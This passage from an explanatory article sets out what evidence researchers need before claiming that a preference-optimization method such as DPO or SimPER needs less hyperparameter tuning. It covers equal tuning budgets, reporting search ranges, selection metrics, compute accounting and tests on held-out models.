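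If runs of different methods take different amounts of compute, the horizontal axis should show compute instead of the number of runs. Lourie and colleagues needed this correction when they used their curves to test whether the number of epochs was worth tuning, because longer runs take more compute. After making it, they found weak evidence that keeping the default of three epochs was better than searching from one to four.

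The bands assume that each run uses an independent random setting, so they don't apply directly to the fixed grids in papers on preference objectives. The unbiased estimate can still be interpreted for a grid, where it is the average result of trying n of the grid's settings in random order. But any such curve depends on the search range, and a method will seem quick to tune if its range contains only good values.

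### The minimum evidence for a claim of less tuning

Few papers report enough for a reader to judge whether a method reduces tuning. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on natural language processing. They found that 74% reported the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the search ranges.

The methods being compared should get equal tuning budgets. Patterson and colleagues consider testing the same number of settings for every method to be the minimum. With 12 runs each, DPO could try four learning rates with three values of β, and SimPER could try 12 learning rates, which would also show how wide a range of learning rates works well for SimPER. Plotting each method's expected best score against the number of runs, up to 12, would then show which method is ahead at each budget.

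Giving each method the same number of runs is still unfair if one method starts with a better search range. The paper should report the range for every hyperparameter and explain how it was chosen. The learning rates tested should extend past the best one for each method. If a range comes from earlier experiments on the same model and dataset, those experiments are part of the search.

The count should therefore include pilot runs, failed runs and abandoned ideas. It helps to separate the tuning that designers do once from the tuning that every user repeats. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) does this for steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations. Its training method has one more hyperparameter than the alternative and takes up to 768 additional runs to set up, but it saves the equivalent of 14 runs on each new vector, so it needs fewer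 runs overall after about 55 vectors. A long search for good defaults for a preference objective could likewise be justified if enough people reused them, but only if the paper reports both the designers' tuning and the users' tuning.

Designers should use separate data for choosing settings and for computing final scores, and should retrain the chosen setting with new seeds. This gives an unbiased score for that setting, although the search may have missed a better one. Patterson and colleagues suggest repeating the selection many times on random resamples of the same runs, which shows how often a different setting would have been chosen and how much the final score would have changed.

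Validation loss isn't good enough for choosing hyperparameter settings. When Mahadik and colleagues selected the DPO setting with the lowest validation loss, its average regret on chat benchmarks was 0.62, and for the smallest model it was the worst setting in the grid. The best setting also depends on the benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4e-7 on chat benchmarks and 2e-6 on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers should name the selection score before the search begins, since otherwise they can choose whichever benchmark makes their method look easiest to tune.

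Studies should report total compute in GPU-hours or another unit, including the compute used for reference models, discriminators, and generating and judging answers. Counting complete runs can overstate the compute a search needs. Mahadik and colleagues found that partial runs gave useful information about how settings ranked after 20% to 30% of training, so a developer could stop the weakest runs early. If a comparison allows this for one method, it should allow it for the others.

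The last requirement is a test on a model that was not used in the search. The designers should fix the learning rate, or a rule for calculating it, before they train the new model, and do the same for the objectives they compare against. A wide sweep on the new model afterwards shows how much each method lost by not being tuned. The test is needed because settings carry over poorly even within one model family. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings could change sharply between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3, and that the best settings for one preference dataset were not reliable for another. A claim meant to hold for new models and new data should therefore pass this test on both.
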